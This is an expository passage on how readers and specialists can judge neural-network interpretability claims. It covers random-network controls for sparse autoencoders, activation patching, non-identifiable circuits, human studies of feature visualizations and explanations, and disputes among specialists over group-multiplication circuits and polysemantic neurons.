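However, a method's result in these tests depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes new tasks in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these tasks. Their maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the maps of a random network. A failure is therefore a reason not to use a method on a particular kind of problem, but it may not be a reason to discard the method altogether.

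### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Many recent claims about language models rely on sparse autoencoders, a common form of the second network that researchers train to find features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using five versions of each model.

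| Version | What the researchers did | Scores for feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model as it was | Well above chance in the largest model |
| Random, vocabulary kept | Replaced all weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores | Often close to the trained model |
| Fully random | Replaced all weights | Often close to the trained model |
| Before training | Took the weights from before the first training step | Often close to the trained model |
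| Noise | Kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred | Near chance in the largest model |

To score the labels, they had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages on which a feature was active and write a description. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and had to decide, from the description, whether the marks were in the right places. They did this for 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the three kinds of random model overlap. (The gap was wider in the smallest models.)

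Some of the features from the random networks look sensible at first. One, in layer 12 of the largest model before training, responds to "trainers". Its top passages are about tennis coaches, training simulators for professionals and Asics running shoes, which have only the word in common. Another, in layer 20 of the fully random version, responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described this feature as nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something", a description any reader of the passages would reject.

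Heap and colleagues, who do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider mix of tokens, while features in random models still responded to only one or a few. So it helps to ask whether the passages behind a label share an idea or only a word. The "rabbit" feature in Claude does better on this test than a word detector would, because it was active at a line break before the word "rabbit" had appeared in the text.

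Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) left the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder learns when each feature is active and which direction in the activations that feature stands for. They fixed one or the other at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. They compared these restricted autoencoders with normal ones on four common measures.

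| Measure | Normal | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| How well the features reproduce the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Whether labels match the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Whether single features pick out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Whether changing features edits the model's output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Calling these autoencoders "random" is a slight overstatement, because each still learned something, and in the loosest version a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from where it started. Even so, if high scores meant that an autoencoder had found the model's own concepts, we would expect normal training to make a much bigger difference. The result in the last row is especially troubling because it measures an intervention.

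Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 features they chose themselves. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. When all features were equally common, one of those three designs recovered only three features, while the fourth design recovered 99.9%. So autoencoders can find the right features, but reproducing the activations well is not evidence that they have.

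### Activation patching, step by step

Researchers usually use activation patching, the pasting technique that Ma and Rui used on their rhymes, to test for causes instead of relying on labels and correlations. Suppose someone wants to know which attention heads in GPT-2 Small cause it to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The experiment goes as follows, with invented numbers.

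1. Run the model on this sentence, the clean prompt, and save all its activations. Subtract the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The result is 3, so it prefers "Mary".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs just enough to change the answer: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The result is −1, so it now prefers "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one head at the last position with the output that this head had on the clean prompt. Let the model compute everything after that as usual. The result is 2.
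4. Divide the change due to the patch by the whole gap between the two prompts:

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

The patch recovers 75% of the gap. Repeating this for each of the model's 144 heads shows which of them can shift the answer.

The 75% this head recovers can overlap with what other heads recover, so it isn't the head's share of the total effect. A second head might recover 60% when patched on its own, bringing the sum to 135%, which can happen when both supply the same information. One can also patch in the other direction, copying the head's output on the corrupted prompt into the clean run. If other heads make up for the damage, the result may only drop from 3 to 2.5, which is 12.5% of the gap. Someone who reads only one of the head's two figures will think it either vital or marginal.

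The outcome also depends on the corrupted prompt, because patching can reveal only what differs between the two runs. Both prompts above mention Mary and then John. A head that only carries the information that these two people are in the story has the same output in both runs, so patching it recovers nothing. If the corrupted prompt is about Anna and Tom, patching the same head may recover a lot. Sheng and Fu (2026) make this point about the same task in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. Swapping the names can make different heads look necessary than altering the sentence template does, and we can't tell from the model's behaviour alone which result reflects the mechanism.

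The choice of metric also matters. The next table adds a second invented head, B, to head A from the example. The middle row shows the probability of "Mary" when only the two names are counted, calculated from the difference in their scores.

| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | A patched | B patched | A recovers | B recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in scores | 3 | −1 | 2 | −0.12 | 75% | 22% |
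| Probability of "Mary" | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 90% | 29% |
| Is "Mary" the top answer? | yes | no | yes | no | 100% | 0% |

Suppose a researcher includes in the circuit every head that recovers at least a quarter of the gap. They would include B if they used probabilities but not if they used either of the other metrics, even though the network is the same. None of the three metrics is wrong, so a reader should want to know whether the researchers tried more than one.

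### When do two models share a circuit?

Sheng and Fu show how much can depend on a choice few readers would think to ask about. They trained transformers with about 416 million weights to find the next step in short logic proofs. One was an ordinary model, and another had 75% of its weights forced to zero. Sheng and Fu wanted to know whether the two used the same circuit.

For each model, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. They measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of ten with eight heads in common have an overlap of 8/12, or about 0.67. On proofs that both models got right, the average overlap was 0.666, which looks like good evidence that the models share most of the mechanism.

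But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke these ties by taking the heads in numerical order, so both lists tended to fill up with the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the models, circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to about 0.028, or roughly half a head in common out of ten. On a second set of outputs, in which the models narrowly failed, it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

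Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, and random sampling gave 0.155. A difference this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.32), although this doesn't prove that there is no real difference.

High numbers can be just as misleading without a baseline. When Sheng and Fu extracted the circuit twice from the same model, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap there is weak evidence that the method reliably finds the same connections.

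Other claims in the paper held up better. Some components belonged to the circuit for a combined proof, such as one that needs both an "and" and an "or", but not to the circuits for its simpler parts. Removing them from the sparse model reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the simpler proofs, which serve as a control, stayed at 99.5% or more, so the removal probably didn't just break the model. The wide range suggests that these components matter a great deal for some kinds of proof and not much for others. All these results come from one family of artificial tasks, so the numbers won't carry over to language models in general. The problem with ties, however, could arise wherever someone ranks heads by a count.

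### Several circuits, one behaviour

Even if researchers choose sensible prompts and metrics and their results are free of noise, it may be impossible to tell which of several circuits is the right one. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that the evidence can't single out one explanation, no matter how much there is.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues describe a small network that receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network therefore passes on its input by two routes. A common way to test a proposed circuit is to set everything outside it to 0 and check whether the output is still correct. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass this test.

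Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. That preference rules out "A and B together", which is the correct description, and leaves a tie between "A alone" and "B alone". Since A and B are interchangeable, no general preference for simple or elegant explanations can break the tie.

A different kind of intervention does show which circuit is right. A researcher gives the network a 0, forces one unit to 1, and compares the output with each circuit's prediction.

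| | Output if A is forced to 1 | Output if B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by "A alone" | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted by "B alone" | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted by "A and B together" | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the units to force are obvious. In a large network, some backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and finding interventions that expose them is an open problem.

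In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a behaviour has only one explanation that meets the field's own standards. They searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even among circuits that were both accurate and minimal. They also found such explanations for random networks.

A network may well compute its output in some particular way, whether or not anybody can find out what it is. The network in the example does, and it uses both units. But a researcher who wants to report the true mechanism still needs evidence that excludes the alternatives. Others care less about finding the true mechanism and judge an explanation by whether it helps to predict and control the network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues lean towards this view and recommend reporting all the explanations that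 fit, along with the purpose for which one was chosen.

Even when the mechanism is non-identifiable, a researcher who has tested only "A alone" can say that A is sufficient to produce the right output on the inputs tested, but not that A is necessary or that B plays no part. If the output were dangerous and a developer removed A to prevent it, the network would still produce it through B.

### Four questions that need no mathematics

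A reader can ask about controls without being able to carry them out.

Researchers should check whether a random network gives the same result. It is a bad sign if they compare their result only with guessing, as one could have done with the sentiment probes, or with pure noise, which is too easy to beat. The extra computation is rarely a good reason to skip this control. According to Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, several controls of this kind take no more than a single run of the model per random draw. But beating a random network only shows that training made a difference. A claim that a model plans ahead would pass this test even if the model had only learned to count by twos. The test can also cast doubt on a correct claim, because a random network may match the result when the information is already in the input words, even if the trained model uses that information.

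A non-specialist can check how a paper's examples were chosen. A handful of striking cases is weak evidence if the paper doesn't say how many others were examined. So is a list of the passages that activate a feature most strongly, with nothing about the weaker ones. Random selection is better. Lindsey and colleagues tested their rhyme interventions on a random sample of 25 poems, and Heap and colleagues drew their 100 features at random. But readers still can't tell whether selection took place earlier, for example because the team tried five tasks and wrote up the one that worked. A fair sample can also still produce a misleading score, as the features from random networks show.

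A non-specialist can check whether the researchers changed anything inside the model, and whether they changed something else for comparison. If the only evidence is a heat map, a probe or a labelled feature, the activation may have no effect on the output. Changing only the component they believed in isn't enough either. In the preschool example, a reader might ask what Claude says about its age when researchers triple a feature unrelated to children. Sheng and Fu made such a comparison when they removed the connections they had ranked highest in their models. In 16 of 18 cases, this did more damage than removing random connections did on average. Still, an intervention can fail because the model has a backup route, or succeed by opening a route the model doesn't normally use, and a reader can't detect either problem just from knowing that someone intervened.

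A reader can ask what result would have counted against the claim. If the researchers could have explained any outcome, the experiment didn't test it. For example, if they take an active "rabbit" feature as evidence of planning but blame a missing one on the limits of their substitute network, no single poem can refute them. Lindsey and colleagues openly acknowledge this ambiguity. Olsson and colleagues ran a riskier test when they altered one-layer models so that these could form induction heads. If in-context learning hadn't improved sharply, that would have counted against their theory. Readers usually can't tell whether researchers named the unwelcome result before or after seeing the data, which is why psychologists began to register their predictions in advance. Even a claim that passes a risky test may have a rival that predicts the same result. If a behavior continues after someone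 switches off component B, component A alone may produce it, but it's also possible that either component is enough.

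## How well do people without training judge explanations of networks in experiments?

The experiments that come closest to measuring how well untrained people judge explanations test a simple skill, using an explanation to make a prediction. Researchers show people pictures that are supposed to explain what a unit inside an image classifier responds to, then count how often they correctly predict its response to a new picture.

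### Picking the picture a unit prefers

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. A unit here is one of the network's pattern detectors, with its activation averaged over the whole image. One popular way to explain a unit is feature visualization, where a program starts from an image, typically random noise, and changes the pixels step by step to maximize the unit's activation. A simpler way is to collect the photographs that activate the unit most.

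In each trial, participants saw nine pictures that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one of each kind, and participants had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Ten people who knew this type of network took part in the first experiment. They got 82% right with the synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs, and were close to chance with no examples. The researchers had intended the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

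The second experiment compared 10 experts with 13 lay people. The researchers told the lay participants that the pictures were the "favorite images" of a "computer program", so these participants didn't need to know what an activation is. The two groups did about equally well (p = 0.44). With nine pictures from each extreme, participants got 91% right using photographs and 72% using synthetic pictures. With a single picture, they got 73% right using photographs and about 65% using synthetic ones.

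This supports the idea that anyone can check a feature label by looking at the examples it is based on. But 23 people are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points between experts and lay people. The task also gives experts little chance to use what they know, because knowing how a network is trained doesn't help anyone notice that nine photographs all contain stripes.

Picking the right picture is also easier than saying what a unit responds to. An interpretability claim has to put this into words, but participants in this task didn't have to. When Borowski and colleagues looked through the individual units afterwards, they were often surprised by correct choices they couldn't explain.

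### Covering part of the picture

If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs' faces, we can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes. Supporters of feature visualization argue that synthetic pictures isolate what causes the activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested how well 323 crowd workers could judge the effect of covering part of a photograph on a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Each person saw one kind of reference picture (synthetic pictures, photographs,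 a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the important part) or none.

| How the choice was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| By people who saw no reference pictures | 60% |
| By a rule: take the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |
| By a rule: take the copy whose covered patch was plainer | 63% |
| By people who saw reference pictures of any kind | 66–67% |

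With synthetic pictures as explanations, people are right 67% of the time, 17 percentage points above chance. Ten of those points are there without any explanation, presumably because people assume that a network trained to recognize objects responds to the object in the photograph. The synthetic pictures add the other seven, and photographs used as explanations add nearly the same. A paper that reported only "67%, well above chance" would be accurate but would mislead readers about how much the pictures explain.

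Low scores in such a task can mean that people read the explanation badly or that the explanation doesn't contain the answer. Two of the researchers took the test to find out which. They had designed it and knew the network well, but they scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. So the main problem was probably the pictures, and training the participants would not have helped much.

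### Beyond the best examples

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a much larger version of the first task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They recruited more than 1,900 crowd workers and tested 767 units from nine networks. When the explanations were photographs, people got about 80% right. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than Inception V1, which was almost a decade old.

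The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The reference pictures stayed the same, but the test pictures no longer came from the extremes of the unit's activation. At the first level of difficulty, they came from the 99th percentile, so the preferred picture still activated the unit more than about 99% of pictures do. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic pictures. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

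The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded very strongly to dogs and a little less strongly to carpets, because nobody could learn about the carpets from nine pictures of dogs. The researchers looked for signs of this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This is some evidence against the problem, though two overlapping kinds of response could also produce a smooth curve. In either case, people can learn little from nine pictures about what the unit does most of the time. In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 produce activations at or above the 99th percentile.

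The same caution applies to features in language models. Checking a "rabbit" label only against the passages that activate the feature most strongly is the easy version of the task.

Having people judge explanations for a whole network is expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of Inception V1 would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude would cost over $100 million. This is presumably one reason Heap and colleagues had a language model score their feature labels. Those scores therefore don't directly measure how people would have judged the labels.

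### Data scientists who trusted the chart

In all these tasks, participants could take the explanation at face value, but a reader of a research claim has to consider that something may be wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether people notice such problems.

Researchers observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each had a data set, a model trained on it and a tool that charts how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. The model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted several flaws. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a strange jump in predicted income at that age.

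Four of the 11 participants noticed a problem with age. Only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names ("Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt"). Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, which they could have guessed without looking at a chart. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six issues, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One said about the jump at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

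Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. They showed about half of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa. This resembles the random-network test, except that it tested the readers. If readers can judge explanations, those who saw the correct charts should react differently from those who saw the rearranged ones.

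Participants who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct ones. But they rated the explanations as about equally reasonable, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and thought the model about as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment. One participant, who had seen the correct charts, praised the model for predicting that widowed people earn more, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit.

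All participants had access to a tutorial, but when the researchers asked them what the score on the charts meant, only 2% to 6% described it accurately, depending on the type of chart. Around half did not understand it at all.

Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer were better at reading values off the charts, less willing to deploy the model, and less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call the last two relationships strong, but the correlations are only −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounts for about 3% and 7% of the variation. People who felt surer that they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49).

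These participants are like the machine-learning engineer who doesn't work on interpretability. Their mistakes suggest that general technical training doesn't reliably make people sceptical of an explanation. However, the models were not neural networks, and the charts showed how inputs affect predictions, not what happens inside the model. People might read an unfamiliar circuit diagram more carefully than a bar chart, or they might be more easily impressed by it.

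Technical training may also change why people trust an explanation. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports hints from a case study that people's professional and educational backgrounds affect how understandable they find explanations and how much they trust them. Ehsan and colleagues followed this up in *The Who in XAI* (2024), comparing people with and without a background in AI. Participants judged robots that explained their actions in different ways, including one that displayed only numbers. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, but for different reasons. People without a background in AI tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence, while those with one thought they could use the numbers, even when they didn't understand them.

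### The feeling of understanding

People may feel that they understand an explanation when they don't. They overestimate how well they understand bicycles, tides and other complicated things, and lower their estimate when they have to explain them. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who use explanations of a model overestimate how well they understand it. The model predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red and blue shading showing how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people did the study under supervision, and 107 crowd workers did it on their own. Most had no practical knowledge of AI. At several points, participants rated their understanding from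 1 to 7.

| When they rated themselves | Supervised | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, such as what risk the model would predict for a new borrower. The supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. People who had rated themselves above the middle of the scale therefore got about one more question right than they would have by guessing. By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the crowd workers had lowered their rating.

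Everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's actual understanding. It does show that the explanations made people feel they understood more, at least among the crowd workers. This feeling went away when they saw their test results, but taking the test alone didn't dispel it.

Writing an explanation of 50 to 100 words lowered the ratings of supervised participants, who spent about 11 minutes on it. The crowd workers spent under seven minutes, and their ratings hardly changed. This suggests that before readers of an interpretability claim decide they understand how a model "plans its rhymes", they could try to write down what the model does at each step and what would happen if someone changed one of the steps. They will need to do this carefully, and they will still need something to check their answer against.

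The loan model was a collection of 100 decision trees, not a neural network. But the illusion appears with so many subjects, from crossbows to mental disorders, that it probably appears with neural networks too. The illusion is also a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only how well people feel they understand. Researchers still study this feeling. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) is about how explanations generated by language models affect people's perceived understanding of charts that explain AI, and their perceived trust in those charts.

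### Irrelevant detail about the machinery

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) showed that irrelevant information about the brain can make explanations of the mind more convincing. Participants read descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by either a good explanation or a circular one that merely restated the phenomenon. Some versions also mentioned brain scans or brain regions that added nothing to the logic.

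The participants were 81 adults without training in neuroscience, 22 students taking an introductory course in it and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the circular ones. But the untrained adults and the students found explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, and the effect was especially large for circular explanations. The students still showed this effect after a semester of instruction. The experts did not show it, and they liked some of the good explanations less when they included superfluous neuroscience.

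Other researchers have since replicated the effect several times, but it has limits. Brain images, which many people had suspected of being particularly persuasive, seem to add little or nothing. Michael and colleagues (2013) found almost no effect of these images in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. The effect also may not be specific to neuroscience, since Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found the same preference in several other sciences when an explanation included irrelevant information about smaller parts or more fundamental processes. And these experiments mostly measured how satisfying or good people found an explanation, not whether they believed it or acted on it.

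The result about smaller parts is the most worrying here, because every interpretability claim explains behaviour by pointing to smaller parts. The experiments were not about neural networks, so whether the effect carries over to them is a guess. The parts are also often relevant to the behaviour, as in the preschool example, where changing the feature changed Claude's answer.

Circular explanations are easy to produce with features. Suppose researchers label a feature "I don't know" because it is active when a model declines to answer. If they then explain that the model declined because this feature was active, they have only described the behaviour again in terms of a feature. A reader can check for this by removing the sentence about the feature and seeing what the explanation loses. It loses very little if the researchers have only observed that the feature is active. If they have also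 switched the feature off and found that the model then answers, the explanation loses a prediction that could have failed.

### Judging a research claim is a different task

None of these experiments had people judge an interpretability claim as it would appear in a paper or news story. Each task approximates one part of that judgment.

| What a reader has to judge | Closest task in these experiments | What the task omits |
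|---|---|---|
| Does the label fit the feature? | Picking the picture a unit prefers | Putting the answer into words, and rejecting a bad label |
| Does this part cause the behaviour? | Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph | Changing something inside the network |
| Is something wrong with the evidence? | Noticing flaws planted in a data set | Missing controls, selected examples, a convenient metric |
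| Does the explanation support its conclusion? | Rating explanations in psychology | Neural networks |
| Does the result hold for other inputs and models? | Picking among less extreme pictures | Other networks, and the wording of the claim |

The biggest difference is that participants in the picture tasks use the explanation to find a right answer, which the researchers know from the unit's activation. A reader of a paper has to decide whether to accept the explanation itself, usually without an answer key. Some lay participants matched photographs as well as experts did, but we can't tell from their scores whether they would be just as good at this second task or much worse.

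Kaur and colleagues came closest to testing the second task when they rearranged the charts. A similar experiment on interpretability claims would be feasible. One could show lay people, engineers and interpretability researchers the labels and passages that Heap and colleagues collected, and ask them which features come from a random network. One could also give people two versions of a short report, identical except that one compares the result with a random network and the other compares it only with guessing.

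Such an experiment would have to include sound claims as well as flawed ones. Given ten of each, a person who rejects every claim would be right about all ten flawed ones and wrong about all ten sound ones, which is no better than guessing. Tests of training also need both kinds. If every heat map in the final test is misleading, a course that teaches people to be suspicious of heat maps will look successful even if its graduates can no longer recognize a good one.

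## How far do specialists agree when they check each other's claims?

In two recent disputes, specialists who examined the same kind of network reached different conclusions, and the reasons in one dispute were quite different from those in the other. Readers may prefer to wait for specialists to judge interpretability claims, since there are no known correct answers to check them against, but that works only if the specialists agree.

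### Two explanations of the same multiplication

The first dispute is about small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the same set. One element changes nothing when combined with others, and every element has an opposite that undoes it. When three elements are combined in a row, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is combined first.

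There are six ways to rearrange a row of three cards, counting leaving them alone, and together they form a group. If the cards start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC. Then moving every card one place to the right, with the last card going to the front, gives CBA. The two steps together have the same effect as swapping the outer cards. Mathematicians call this combination the product of the two rearrangements.

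Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, which makes 14,400 ordered pairs of rearrangements. Researchers train a network on some of these pairs. The network receives an arbitrary label for each rearrangement and must output the label of the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. It learns to get the remaining pairs right too, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

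Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained this with representations, a standard way to write each element of a group as a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. For cards, the matrix can consist of zeros and ones, where a 1 in row 3 and column 1 means that the card in position 1 goes to position 3. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in its hidden layer and compares the result with every possible answer c:

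score(c) = trace(M(a) M(b) M(c⁻¹))

Here b is the first rearrangement, a is the second, c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With these matrices, the score is the number of cards that c puts in the right place. (Real networks use more compact matrices, and often several kinds at once.)

The evidence came from several parts of the network. The formula closely matched the output scores, and the weights that process the inputs contained the entries of the matrices. Removing the part of the scores that the formula predicts ruined the network's performance, but removing the rest did not.

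Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six cards and concluded instead that the networks sort rearrangements into cosets. A coset is the set produced by combining every element of a smaller group inside the full group with the same fixed rearrangement. For example, if the smaller group is all rearrangements that leave the first card in place, one of its cosets is all rearrangements that send the first card to position 3.

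A neuron can use cosets to check a product without multiplying any matrices. In the example, the first step sends the first card to position 2, and the second step sends whatever is in position 2 to position 3. The two positions match, so the product sends the first card to position 3. The neuron only has to subtract one number from another, and it stays inactive if the difference is zero. Otherwise, it or a partner with reversed signs becomes active and lowers the score of every answer that sends the first card to position 3.

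Stander and colleagues tested this by reversing the signs of the two numbers. If the neurons subtract, reversing both signs should do no harm, because equal numbers still cancel, but reversing only one should do severe harm. They found both effects.

### Why good evidence did not decide it

An example with three cards is enough to show why the first team's evidence was weaker than it looked. The table lists the six possible answers, each with its score from the matrix formula and the number of coset checks it fails.

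| Possible answer | Cards in the right place (matrices) | Failed checks (cosets) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap positions 1 and 3 (correct) | 3 | 0 |
| Leave all cards alone | 1 | 2 |
| Move every card one place right | 1 | 2 |
| Move every card one place left | 1 | 2 |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 |

The two numbers always add up to 3, so both mechanisms rank the answers identically. (In a real network, the size of a mismatch depends on the numbers a neuron uses, but such differences can average out over many neurons.) We would therefore expect a close match between the formula and the output scores on either account. The two accounts differ about what happens in the hidden layer, so this isn't a case of non-identifiability, where no evidence could single out one explanation.

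A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), combined the two accounts. It found that the neurons' weights do come from representations, as the first team said, but that the hidden layer makes comparisons instead of multiplying matrices, and the coset patterns result from how it makes them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode to argue that the field needs a system for auditing its experiments. It points out that both earlier papers were peer reviewed, seemed credible and were partly correct, but their methods were too different to compare their conclusions.

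Wu and colleagues also put their own account to an unusually strict test by turning it into a proof of the networks' accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs always shows how accurate such a network is. A correct explanation should allow a shortcut, since a network that works by comparing positions doesn't need a separate check for every pair. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the shortcut guarantees little or nothing. For five cards, the proof took about a third as long as the full check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the rest of the networks, the new account guaranteed less than 95%, either because it misses something about them or because the proof underestimates their accuracy.

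The researchers in this dispute trained the networks themselves, could read every weight and could try every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model. They included Nanda, a co-author of the first paper and one of the best-known researchers in the field. A mathematician could have checked the algebra in both papers and found no errors without settling the dispute, which was about which algebra the weights carry out.

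### The cat and the car

The second dispute is about a claim you can understand without algebra. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that most neurons in modern language models have one recognizable job.

Many researchers had believed that neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning each responds to several unrelated things. That belief is a main reason for training sparse autoencoders, and Cammarata had helped spread it. In 2020, he co-wrote a paper that presented a neuron in Inception V1 as polysemantic because it responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks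 Are 'Already Clean'*.

A person without training can test such an idea, at least if someone supplies the activations. The Effective Altruism Forum explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* describes the right test. If a neuron responds to something that cats and cars have in common, such as sleekness, then it should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. But the explainer reports that researchers had run experiments of this kind on similar neurons, which responded only to cats and cars. A lay reader who understood the logic would therefore have accepted the view that Cammarata now rejects.

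The specialists don't seem to have tried very hard to find a shared feature. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata had studied the model for thousands of hours, and he told MIT Technology Review that he eventually saw the V shape in about five seconds. Agreement among specialists is less informative when most of them rely on the same few examples and haven't rechecked them.

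### From 1.7% to 90%

In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, he and his colleagues could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. He now estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Much of the excitement was about the 1.7% and 90% figures.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues obtained the older figure automatically in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used only this explanation to guess how active the neuron would be at each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A correlation of 0.7 means that the explanation accounts for about half of the variation (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). According to *superposition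 is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, 5,203 neurons scored above 0.7, which is 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

The new figure instead counts poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. In GPT-2, a neuron's output hardly goes below zero, so it effectively has only one pole to explain. In Qwen3, the output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two poles can respond to different things.

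Suppose a model has 100 neurons and 180 of their 200 poles have one main job. The other 20 poles could belong to as few as 10 neurons or as many as 20, so between 80 and 90 neurons have one main job at each end. Even these neurons may have different jobs at their two ends. A neuron that responds to French at its positive end and to tax law at its negative end adds two to the count of poles with one main job, but someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic.

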